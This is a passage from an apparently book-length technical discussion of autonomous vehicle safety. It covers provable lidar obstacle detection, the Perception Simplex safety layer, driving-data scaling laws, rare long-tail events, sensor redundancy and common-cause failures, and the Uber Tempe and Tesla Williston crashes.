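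This gives a minimum detectable height at each distance. Suppose the lidar is 2.18 metres above the road, an obstacle is 40 metres away, and the nearest beams point down at 3.2°, 2.8° and 2.4°. The first beam hits the road at about 39 metres, and the other two would reach the obstacle at heights of 23 and 51 centimetres. The algorithm is certain to detect anything taller than 51 centimetres. If the obstacle's height is between 23 and 51 centimetres, only the second beam hits it. The slope from the first beam's point on the road to the second beam's point on the obstacle is about 14°, so the algorithm still detects it. It misses anything shorter than 23 centimetres, such as a tyre lying flat on the road. For the main lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the researchers calculated a minimum height of less than half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres.

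The proof holds only under certain conditions:

- **Clear air and ordinary surfaces.** Each beam must return from the first solid thing it meets. Fog, rain, dust and smoke can prevent this, as can extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- **Width.** The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
- **Visible ground.** At least one beam must land on the road in front of the obstacle. This excludes anything within 6.7 metres of the main lidar, although extra lidars mounted lower on the car can cover that area.

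The basic theorem also assumes a flat road, exact measurements and an upright obstacle that touches the ground. The researchers extended it to sloping roads, measurement noise, leaning obstacles and obstacles with a gap underneath. But the proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Depth Clustering also filters out noise and draws boundaries around objects, and an error in those later steps could still lose an obstacle.

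The researchers tested the whole algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that the car could have hit. An automatic check counted 7,402 as detected, and the researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases they blamed the human-made label, which was too large or out of place. In the other ten, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two pieces. They concluded that the algorithm had missed none of the obstacles.

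This is a strong result for clear weather, but the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves. The 7,565 obstacles also include the same objects in successive frames, so they are not independent tests. The labels covered road users, so the test provides little evidence about obstacles such as a fallen ladder or a lost load.

### Catching the obstacles a network misses

A car with only this detector could detect an obstacle ahead but couldn't recognize a traffic light or follow a lane. In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues therefore ran it alongside Baidu's Apollo, an ordinary learned driving system. The car brakes if the lidar algorithm finds an obstacle that Apollo's detections don't cover and the car could hit it before stopping.

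The guarantee applies to stationary obstacles, and only below a maximum speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's braking deceleration, L is the delay before it brakes, and D is the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. In the simulated car, a was 7.5 m/s², L was 0.01 seconds and the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. This gave a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The formula implies that D was only 21 metres, even though the lidar had a range of 100 metres, because its 32 beams were far apart at long distances.

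The delay looks optimistic, since the researchers' worst measured computing times for the added software come to 0.048 seconds. Using that figure lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s. Bad weather lowers it much more. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated car's limit would fall to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, the lidar would reach only one metre, short of the 3.9 metres at which its lowest beam meets the road, so there would be no guarantee at any speed.

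The researchers sent the simulated car towards a stationary vehicle that they had deleted from Apollo's output. They used eight starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and ten starting distances from 10 to 100 metres, with ten runs of each combination. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked immediately. A crash was unavoidable in some of those runs, because a car travelling at 15 m/s can't stop within 10 metres. Above the limit, the car crashed more often than one that braked immediately.

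The experiment supports the guarantee for one kind of fault, a missing detection, and one kind of obstacle, a parked vehicle. It did not include pedestrians, crossing traffic or an object that the network detected but interpreted incorrectly.

The original detector did not identify what objects were, and it also treated everything in its field of view as if it were in the car's lane, which can cause unnecessary braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the detector use lane lines from the learned network, so that it can respond less strongly to an obstacle in the next lane. The paper proves that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection works and does not depend on the network's obstacle detection.

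If both kinds of detection fail, the newer design is less safe than the original. Suppose every fault has a 50% chance of spreading from one component to the next. The chance of a failure in the driving plan is then 75% for the learned system alone, 50% with the original safety layer and 62.5% with the newer one. A joint failure is plausible because, in the main experiments, a single end-to-end model produced both outputs from the same sensor data. Glare, for example, might disturb both. The 2026 design still assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. Its guarantee also covers obstacles moving away, but the researchers describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

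### Comparing with examples and naming concepts

Other researchers have tried to make recognition itself easier to understand, for example by building networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical examples of each class. Such a network might classify an object as a bicycle because one region resembles a stored picture of a wheel and another resembles stored handlebars. The network uses these comparisons to produce its answer, rather than to explain it afterwards. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, note that the prototypes are often repetitive, so a network may base its answer on several versions of the same wheel.

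A prototype need not be a picture. In *PIEDet* (2026), Xiang, Dai and colleagues built an object detector whose prototypes are lists of learned numbers. For each region of the image, it computes a list of features z and compares it with the prototype p for each class:

S = σ(⟨z, p⟩ + b)

The brackets measure how similar the two lists are, b is an adjustment for the class, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. For a person pushing a bicycle, the score might be 0.67 for "bicycle" and 0.65 for "person". An engineer could see that the decision was close and which parts of the image matched each class, but not what the matching numbers represented. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, calls this type of interpretability implicit because the model shows similarity to a prototype without giving the prototype a meaning that people can read.

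PIEDet scored higher on a standard accuracy measure with its prototypes than without them, by 4.7% on a set of dark images and by 1.6% and 4.8% on two sets of foggy ones. But these were tests on still images, and average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* argues that missing someone directly in front of the car matters more than missing someone in a distant crowd. PIEDet's improvement could come largely from detecting objects that the car would not have hit.

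Another approach makes the network pass through named concepts. A first stage turns the image x into scores for concepts such as "legs", "wheels" and "upright", and a second stage uses only those scores to choose a class:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

This design builds concepts in from the start, whereas a sparse autoencoder searches a finished network for them. If f is a short set of rules, an engineer can read and correct it, for instance by adding that legs beside wheels may mean a person pushing a bicycle. But g is still an opaque network, and if it fails to recognise the legs in the dark, even a correct rule in f won't help.

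How much accuracy is lost depends on the list of concepts. If the list leaves out something useful, such as a walking stick, the second stage can't use it. A longer list reduces this loss, but people then have to label more concepts in the training images and check more rules. The network may also encode extra information in the exact values of the scores, in which case "wheels: 0.83" represents more than wheels.

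### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, but the road was dry and had street lighting, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The investigators reconstructed how it classified her from then on:

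| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
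| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an unknown object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. It could predict that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. The system could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

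The car still had time to stop 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was about 48 metres away. Judging by its recorded speed, it needed about 42 metres to stop within its software's braking limits. When the system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time would have required harder braking than the software allowed. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had also programmed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency. After that second, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, since it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The operator, whose phone had been streaming a television show, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

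Perception Simplex would probably have found no fault in this crash, although Bansal and colleagues list it among the fatal collisions that motivated the design. Perception Simplex looks for obstacles missing from the network's list, and the pedestrian was on that list with the wrong labels. She was also crossing the road, which its guarantee does not cover. Bansal and colleagues describe the car's system as ignoring her existence, but the NTSB found that it tracked her until the impact.

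Simpler measures might have saved her. If the system had kept her earlier positions, they would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane, however it classified her. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result could have been worse.

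Because the system's records were readable, investigators could trace the failure through the labels, predicted paths and design rules. Uber then changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a crash. The rule about discarding history was just as readable before the crash, and Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, but to find the danger in advance, someone had to ask what would happen to a person whose label kept changing.

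### What engineers can specify

Engineers can define occupied space and distance in metres and compare a system's output with measurements. For some lidar algorithms, they can also prove when detection will succeed. They can define and check speed in much the same way, since it follows from an object's positions over time. This requires the system to recognise that those positions belong to the same object.

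They cannot yet do this for meaning, such as whether an object is a pedestrian or what that pedestrian intends. People can label a million pictures of pedestrians and count a network's mistakes, but the count covers only those pictures and does not define a pedestrian. Intention is even harder to check, because no sensor measures whether someone at the kerb intends to cross. Their later movement does not reliably show what they intended, because they may have changed their mind.

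A car that assumed the worst about every person near the road would not have to judge their intentions, but it would drive very slowly in cities. Perception Simplex takes a similarly cautious approach to missed obstacles. To decide whether one is dangerous, it takes into account everywhere the obstacle could go before the car stops. Someone who starts walking with an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² covers three metres in two seconds, about the time a car needs to stop from 50 km/h under firm braking. The car would therefore have to slow down for everyone standing within three metres of its path. Human drivers pass most of these people without braking because they expect them to stay where they are, and nobody has yet turned that judgement into a rule that engineers can check.

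## What more driving data can and cannot reduce

The main argument for collecting more driving data is that a model can learn from examples what nobody can write as a rule, such as the judgement that most people at the kerb will stay there. Recordings of a million kerbs show how often people step out and what they were doing just before. A large model can pick up cues that a rule writer might never think of, such as a slight turn of the shoulders. Waymo similarly argues that using a few large models instead of many specialised ones lets the data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what is relevant.

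More examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, and in simple cases the reduction is easy to calculate. Suppose 70% of cyclists in a certain position swing out around a parked van. An estimate of that share from n recordings has a typical error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 4.6 percentage points for 100 recordings and 0.46 for 10,000. The aleatoric uncertainty about whether a given cyclist will swing out stays the same however many recordings there are.

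### What each doubling buys

For a whole driving model, nobody can calculate the benefit of more data in advance. Researchers instead train the same type of model on different amounts of data and fit a curve to the results. This curve, called a scaling law, is usually a power law:

error = E + B / D^β

D is the amount of data, E is the error floor that more data cannot lower, and B and β are fitted constants. Each doubling of the data removes the same percentage of the error above the floor, so each doubling lowers the total error by less than the one before.

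Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured this at NVIDIA with 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Their simple end-to-end model received a front camera image, the car's current motion and a navigation command, and predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. They measured how far the end of that path was from where the human driver had actually gone. With the error of the 16-hour model set to 1, the fitted curve was:

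error = 0.543 + 1.358 / hours^0.396

Each doubling multiplies the error above the floor by 2^−0.396, or about 0.76. The formula gives these results:

| Increase in data | Fall in error above the floor | Fall in total error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 32 hours | 24% | 10.9% |
| 512 to 1,024 hours | 24% | 4.2% |
| 4,096 to 8,192 hours | 24% | 2.0% |
| 8,192 to 16,384 hours (extrapolated) | 24% | 1.6% |

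The average error at 8,192 hours was 91 centimetres, so doubling the data again would reduce it by about 1.4 centimetres. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. If the floor is right, no amount of data would improve this model by more than about 6.6%. These estimates may be optimistic. When the team fitted the curve only to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, the curve predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

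A model with a larger image network reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours of driving data, so the limit came partly from the model. Large errors also became less frequent at a faster rate than the average error fell. As the data increased from 16 to 8,192 hours, the fitted curves show the average error falling by 42% and the share of predictions that missed by more than two metres falling by 59%.

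### Larger models and different planners

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study at Waymo, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The models received the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of road users, but no camera images, and predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

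When Baniodeh and colleagues increased model size, data and computing power together, prediction loss fell as a power law. With ten times as much computing power, the best results came from a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as much data. The best models were around 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers suspect this is partly because a driving model needs more examples to learn the less common kinds of driving.

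Their curve also began to flatten, and a formula with a floor fitted it much better than one without. The flattening might come from real unpredictability in traffic, which no dataset can remove, but the researchers also list the limited size of the dataset, repeated training on the same examples, and information lost between the perception system and the model as possible causes. The flattening therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned everything there is to learn.

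The form of a planner's output can also limit how much the planner gains from more data. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, compared two kinds of planner in the CARLA simulator. One outputs a single path. The other, a diffusion planner, gradually refines random noise into a path, so it can produce different paths for the same scene. The team trained both on five datasets, each about twice the size of the one before, and measured how many of 220 short routes each planner completed successfully.

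With little data, the single-path planner was slightly better than the diffusion planner. After about 8,000 training scenes, the single-path planner improved more slowly, while the diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset. This is probably because a single-path planner averages over different choices. Suppose half the recorded drivers wait behind a cyclist and half overtake. The path with the smallest average error may be a compromise that leaves the car beside the cyclist when oncoming traffic arrives. More recordings of the same two choices would not correct this, but a diffusion planner can learn both and pick one.

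After training on the larger dataset, the diffusion planner could also move out of the way of an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which it had not learned from the smaller one. Its success rate rose from 55% to 73%, but running a red light still contributed to 19% of its failures. The training examples came from a rule-based planner with perfect information about the simulated world, so the results may not carry over to training on recordings of human drivers.

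### Does a smaller error mean safer driving?

As training data increased, NVIDIA's model stopped driving better long before its predictions stopped improving. Naumann and colleagues tested it in closed-loop simulation on two motorway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in lane. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Using a larger planner or altering the training images to suit the simulator made no difference. The researchers attribute the plateau at least partly to compounding errors, which imitation learning is prone to.

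At Waymo, by contrast, closed-loop failures kept falling as the models grew. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect a more human pace rather than fewer crashes. They argue that earlier studies found little connection between open-loop and closed-loop results because those studies compared planners with different designs, while Waymo changed only the scale. That does not explain NVIDIA's plateau, since NVIDIA also kept the same basic design. But Waymo's planner worked from perception outputs and generated 128 possible paths at each step before choosing one, whereas NVIDIA's worked from images and produced a single path. Holtz and colleagues' results suggest that the single path may have been part of the problem.

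Average error is a poor way to choose between planners, especially for rare situations. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared each planned path with an expert driver's in 151 unusual scenes from a Waymo dataset. They checked whether the difference introduced a new threat, using 32 types of unsafe or poor driving based on California's driver handbook. Human annotators and AI models labelled the data together, and people decided unclear cases.

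| Planner | Average distance from expert's path | Paths adding any threat | Paths adding a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine's paths were closest to the expert's on average, but they added threats most often. This can happen because the error measures distance but not direction, so a path half a metre closer to a cyclist than the expert's has the same error as one half a metre further away. For any one planner, though, larger errors tended to come with more threats, which fits Waymo's finding that loss and closed-loop failures fell together in one family of models.

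Three planners are a small sample, and their average errors differ by only 18 centimetres. The labels are also judgements about planned paths, and some labels concern poor driving more than danger. The three researchers who labelled Poutine's paths agreed on 79% of scenes, while annotators from outside the project were less consistent. Even so, the planner with the lowest average error had almost twice as many collision threats as RAP.

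### Ten thousand kinds of rare event

Ordinary driving dominates these averages. In NVIDIA's recordings, for example, the car was keeping its lane 92% of the time. A model could therefore improve steadily on average even if its data lacked many of the situations in the long tail.

A simple calculation shows how slowly a fleet works through them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event and each happens once per 100 million miles on average. A car then meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. After M million miles, the expected number of kinds that the fleet has never met is:

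unseen = 10,000 × e^(−M/100)

| Miles driven | Kinds still unseen | Average distance between unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 miles |
| 100 million | 3,679 | 27,000 miles |
| 200 million | 1,353 | 74,000 miles |
| 400 million | 183 | 546,000 miles |

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. If these numbers were right, a fleet with that much experience would still meet something new about 14 times per million miles.

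The number of kinds of event and their frequency are invented. The formula also assumes that the events are independent, that their frequency never changes, and that the fleet drives everywhere they happen. Its most generous assumption is that one encounter is enough for engineers to notice the event and for the model to learn it. After 200 million miles, each kind would have occurred only twice on average, and probably no more than one or two of the 10,000 would have occurred ten times.

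The result depends heavily on how the rare events are divided among kinds. Suppose there are a million kinds of event instead, each happening once per 10 billion miles. A car still meets one about every 10,000 miles. But after 200 million miles the fleet has met only 2% of the kinds, and a new one still turns up about every 10,200 miles. Doubling the driving to 400 million miles only lengthens that interval to about 10,400 miles.

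In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman argues that real-world driving probably has what statisticians call a heavy tail, in which the combined risk from rare events is too large to ignore. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, doubts that companies will collect enough rare events in the foreseeable future for cars to handle everything by themselves. The world also keeps changing, which creates new kinds of events.

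### Unseen events and familiar ones

Models generalise, so a car may safely handle an event it has never met. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case is not necessarily difficult, even if it never came up during development. A car that has never met a sofa on the road can stop for it as it would for any other obstacle. If a model handled 99% of unseen kinds of event safely, the fleet with 200 million miles would mishandle one every 7.4 million miles, instead of every 74,000 if it mishandled them all. The share of unseen kinds that a model mishandles therefore matters as much as how many there are, and counting miles does not measure that share.

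Generalisation is harder when familiar things appear in a combination that changes what the car should do. In one of Koopman's examples, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. The car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. In another, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole, and the car must wait until the worker turns it round. The training data will contain people, poles and stop signs, but the model also has to learn that it matters whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

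Even plentiful data does not guarantee a good response to something common. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) tested six learned planners under distribution shift, comparing their plans with and without a pedestrian who required a reaction in their input. On a scale from −1 to 1, including the pedestrian improved safety by between 0.00 and 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the human driver's path. When including the pedestrian changed the outcome, it caused a collision about as often as it prevented one. These were open-loop tests, and the human figure is only a rough reference. But pedestrians are common, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to fully explain the planners' poor responses.

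A known fault can be hard to correct, as Waymo's problem with school buses shows. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. However, School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest only days earlier.

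The count does not show how often Waymo's cars stopped correctly, so it is not enough to tell whether they did better than human drivers. It does show that a company can know about a fault, have many chances to record it and still fail to fix it on the first attempt. Koopman speculates that end-to-end training is partly responsible, because engineers may struggle to work out which new training examples would correct a fault.

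### The curse of rarity

Even when rare events are in the training data, a model may learn little from them. Liu and Feng explain why in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. At each step, the training program calculates how to adjust the model's parameters to improve its performance on a batch of examples. This adjustment, called the gradient, is an average over the batch. If only a tiny share of examples contains anything dangerous, most batches contain no such examples, and the gradient provides almost no information about danger.

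Let p be the share of examples that are safety-critical. Liu and Feng compare the usual gradient with one that counts only the contributions of those examples and sets the rest to zero. Both have the same average, but the usual one varies much more from batch to batch:

variance (all examples) ≥ (1/p) × variance (safety-critical examples only)

If one example in a million is safety-critical, the variance is at least a million times larger. With batches of 512 examples, the size Waymo used in its scaling study, such an example would appear about once every 1,950 training steps.

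The proof relies on two assumptions, which Liu and Feng say they made to simplify the analysis. The first is that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. This describes a planner poorly while it is still learning to stay in its lane, but better once it has mastered routine driving. The second is that dangerous examples produce gradients of about the same size as ordinary ones. A planner that drives well in normal traffic probably makes its largest errors in dangerous situations, so those gradients would be larger and the difference in variance smaller. The factor of a million is therefore better read as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement.

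The problem also gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. According to Liu and Feng, ordinary methods for correcting unbalanced data can handle about 1,000 common examples for each rare one, but in driving the ratio is often more than a million to one. They suggest training on more rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and preventing dangerous situations, for example through defensive driving.

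The results of Jeon and colleagues, whose planners recognised dangerous vehicles too late, are consistent with this. In their imitation learning experiments, collisions and road departures became less frequent with more data, but the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

### Finding rare scenes in recordings

If a model learns almost nothing new from most miles, engineers can search for the few it can learn from. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this to build the dataset that Sun and colleagues later used. Waymo set up categories such as construction, cyclists, vehicles cutting in and objects on the road, and searched its recordings using rules and a language model that can process images. The search selected 6,888 of 6.39 million miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that selection, about 0.03% of the original distance.

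This makes training and testing on rare events far more efficient, but only for events that happened in front of a Waymo car and that the search can find. The search rules relied on labels that Waymo's own software produced for objects, their movements and the map. If the software labelled a fallen ladder as a road marking, a search for objects on the road could miss it. Waymo also had a category for scenes that people picked out by hand, which helps with events that fit no rule, if somebody notices them.

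Tesla has proposed a method, called shadow mode, that needs no list of categories. The software compares what it would have done with what the human driver did and flags the differences. Liu and Feng note that the published literature gives no details of how well this works. Shadow mode could find situations nobody had thought of, but it would miss a dangerous moment when the human and the software made the same mistake.

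### Simulating what is missing

Waymo accepts that it cannot find every unusual case on the road, and uses simulation to create some of them before its cars encounter them. One way to do this is to generate many artificial clips from a few real ones. *M4World* (2026) describes a truck carrying trees, which appeared in fewer than five clips among hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. The researchers adapted a video-generating model to those clips and used it to produce many more. After training on the artificial clips, a detector recognised such trucks substantially better and everything else about as well as before. But somebody first had to record the truck and notice that the detector performed poorly on it.

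Video generators follow scaling laws too. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted a law to small models and used it to predict, to within 3.6%, the loss of a model eight times larger than any of them. Training repeatedly on the same recordings also worked about as well as using new ones, so a fixed set of recordings can support more training than expected. However, a lower loss means that the generated video resembles the recordings more closely, not that it includes events missing from them.

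Engineers can also invent situations. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), annotators drew on their own driving experience to list about 80 types of rare scenario. They dropped those that their simulator could not easily represent, such as snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. This left just over 50 types, which they turned into more than 230 scenarios. This method can include situations that have never happened on a real road, but only if an annotator thinks of them.

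Reinforcement learning can find events that nobody listed. At the University of Michigan, Feng, Liu and their colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car. University of Michigan (2023) reported that this method could make testing thousands of times faster. The simulated drivers learned from real traffic data that already contained accidents and near misses.

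In self-play, copies of the planner being trained drive every simulated car. The traffic improves along with the planner, and the cars keep getting into situations that are very rare in human recordings. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first used reinforcement learning to train a small teacher model that received the exact positions of everything nearby. A larger planner that worked from simulated images then drove all the cars and learned to copy what the teacher would do in each situation. Because these situations came from its own driving, the larger planner also learned to recover from its own mistakes. Planners that only imitated recorded driving stopped improving after about 100 million simulated steps, while the self-play planner kept improving.

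The researchers then adapted the planner to real camera images and tested it in HUGSIM, the simulator that Look used for his textbook planners. A single-path version scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the same design trained on human driving. A version that chose between 64 paths gained less, scoring 38.5 against 35.7. In the most extreme scenarios, this version did worse than its human-trained counterpart (21.6 against 32.5). The human-trained version tended to drive fast and outrun the cars trying to hit it. The self-play version gave way and often got stuck, but when it collided, its average speed was 2 m/s, compared with 5.3 m/s for the human-trained version.

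Engineers still had to decide what could exist in the simulated world and how to reward and penalize the teacher, although nobody had to imagine the individual situations. The simulation represented road users and obstacles as plain boxes and left out debris, unusual obstacles and weather. Every run began from a moment in nuPlan's recordings. Pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements, so only the cars could behave in new ways.

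## What more sensors can and cannot reduce

Recordings and simulations give a model more examples to learn from, while an extra sensor gives the car another measurement of its current situation.

Suppose a low sun shines straight into the front camera and turns part of the picture, beside the road, pure white. From a million similar recordings, a model could learn that someone is standing in such a patch 2% of the time. It still could not tell whether anyone is there now, because the white pixels look the same either way. A lidar aimed at the same spot could help. Say it gets a return from 95% of pedestrians and a false return 1% of the time when nobody is there. After a return, the probability of a pedestrian is:

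0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 66%

Without a return, it falls to about 0.1%.

For a car that has only cameras, uncertainty about whether someone is standing in view of a camera whose image has gone white behaves like aleatoric uncertainty, since more training examples don't remove it. But a lidar can detect whether someone is there, so the uncertainty is epistemic for engineers who are still choosing the sensors. A second camera facing the same way would probably go white too, although one at a different angle might not.

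### What each sensor measures

Of the three types of sensor, only the camera can reliably read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate distance from cues such as an object's apparent size, its movement between frames or the difference between two cameras' views. Darkness, glare, fog and a dirty lens all reduce the information in its images.

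Most lidars time a pulse of laser light. If the pulse returns after time t, and c is the speed of light, the distance is:

d = ct / 2

A lidar pulse that returns after 267 nanoseconds has hit something 40 metres away. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night. Bad weather can make it fail, as can glass, mirror-like or very dark surfaces, so Bansal and colleagues' proof excluded these cases.

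Radar measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the returning wave:

Δf = 2vf / c

For a car radar at 77 gigahertz, an object approaching at 10 m/s shifts the frequency by about 5.1 kilohertz. The shift depends only on movement towards or away from the radar, so a pedestrian walking straight across its view produces almost none. Radar is also poor at locating objects from side to side. With a resolution of one degree, two objects 100 metres away can blur together if they are less than about 1.7 metres apart. A stopped truck can look much like a sign or a bridge over the road, and some driver-assistance systems ignore many returns from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges.

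Cameras, lidar and radar fail for different physical reasons, so adding a second type of sensor can remove uncertainty that more camera footage cannot. But they do not fully replace one another. If glare hides a traffic light from the camera, neither lidar nor radar can detect its colour. Waymo also uses its detailed map as an input and finds it especially helpful in poor visibility. The map can show that the junction has a traffic light, but not whether the light is red.

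### Two detectors that each miss one object in 10,000

Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one object in 10,000, and the car reacts if either detects something. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same object once in 100 million:

p² = 0.0001² = 0.00000001

Now suppose that 1% of each system's misses come from a cause that defeats both. Reliability engineers write the shared fraction as β, and the probability that both systems miss becomes:

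βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is one in a million, about 100 times larger than the second, so the shared causes determine almost the whole result.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both systems miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 object in 100 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 50 million |
| 1% | 1 in 990,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

With β still at 1%, making both systems ten times better would reduce the joint misses only by a factor of about ten, rather than the 100 expected if they failed independently. A third system would hardly help if the same causes made it fail too.

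Heavy rain blurs the camera's picture and scatters the lidar's pulses, so both sensors can fail together. Training data can also cause shared errors, though less obviously. If the people who labelled the recordings overlooked fallen ladders, a camera network and a lidar network trained on those labels may both learn to treat ladders as part of the road. The software may also misinterpret the scene even when the sensors work perfectly. Uber's car in Tempe tracked the woman it killed but repeatedly mispredicted her path, and cars with all three types of sensor have driven into closed lanes.

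### Mobileye's case for separate systems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has proposed building two sensing systems that share as little as possible. One uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each produces its own complete picture of the road.

Part of the attraction is that separate systems could be much easier to test. If a system gets through N objects without a miss, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/N. Showing that one system misses fewer than one object in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 objects. Showing directly that the pair misses fewer than one in 100 million takes about 300 million. Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that engineers can test the systems separately and multiply the results,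 as long as the failures are close enough to independent:

P(both fail) ≤ c × p₁ × p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and c measures how far the systems depart from independence. The paper accepts that fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the two make different mistakes, because cameras tend to miss real objects while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there.

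It is hard to show that c is small. In the example above, a shared cause behind just 1% of misses makes c about 100. To check, engineers could collect objects that the camera system missed and count how many the lidar system also missed. Ruling out a shared fraction above 1% would take about 300 camera misses, which means testing on about 3 million objects. Ruling out a fraction above 0.01%, roughly the limit for multiplying the two miss rates, would take 30,000 misses and 300 million objects, as much testing as the separate tests were supposed to avoid. Cameras and lidars rely on different physics, which is a good reason to expect a small c in ordinary conditions, but dense fog can shorten a lidar's range so much that it misses real objects too.

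Separate systems can also miss a person whom a single network could detect. A network that receives all the raw data can combine a faint shape in the camera image with a faint radar echo, whereas two separate systems might each reject their half of the evidence. Waymo's shared encoder can use such combinations, but a fault in it could affect how the car interprets data from every sensor.

### The white trailer

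The Tesla Model S in a fatal Florida crash had radar as well as a camera, though accounts of the crash often focus on the camera. On 7 May 2016, the car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) near Williston with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), it struck a refrigerated semitrailer that was turning left across the car's side of the highway.

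Varshney and Alemzadeh cite this crash as an example of the uncertainty that self-driving cars face, but wrongly say that the truck driver died. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, records that the Tesla's driver was killed. The car's automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake.

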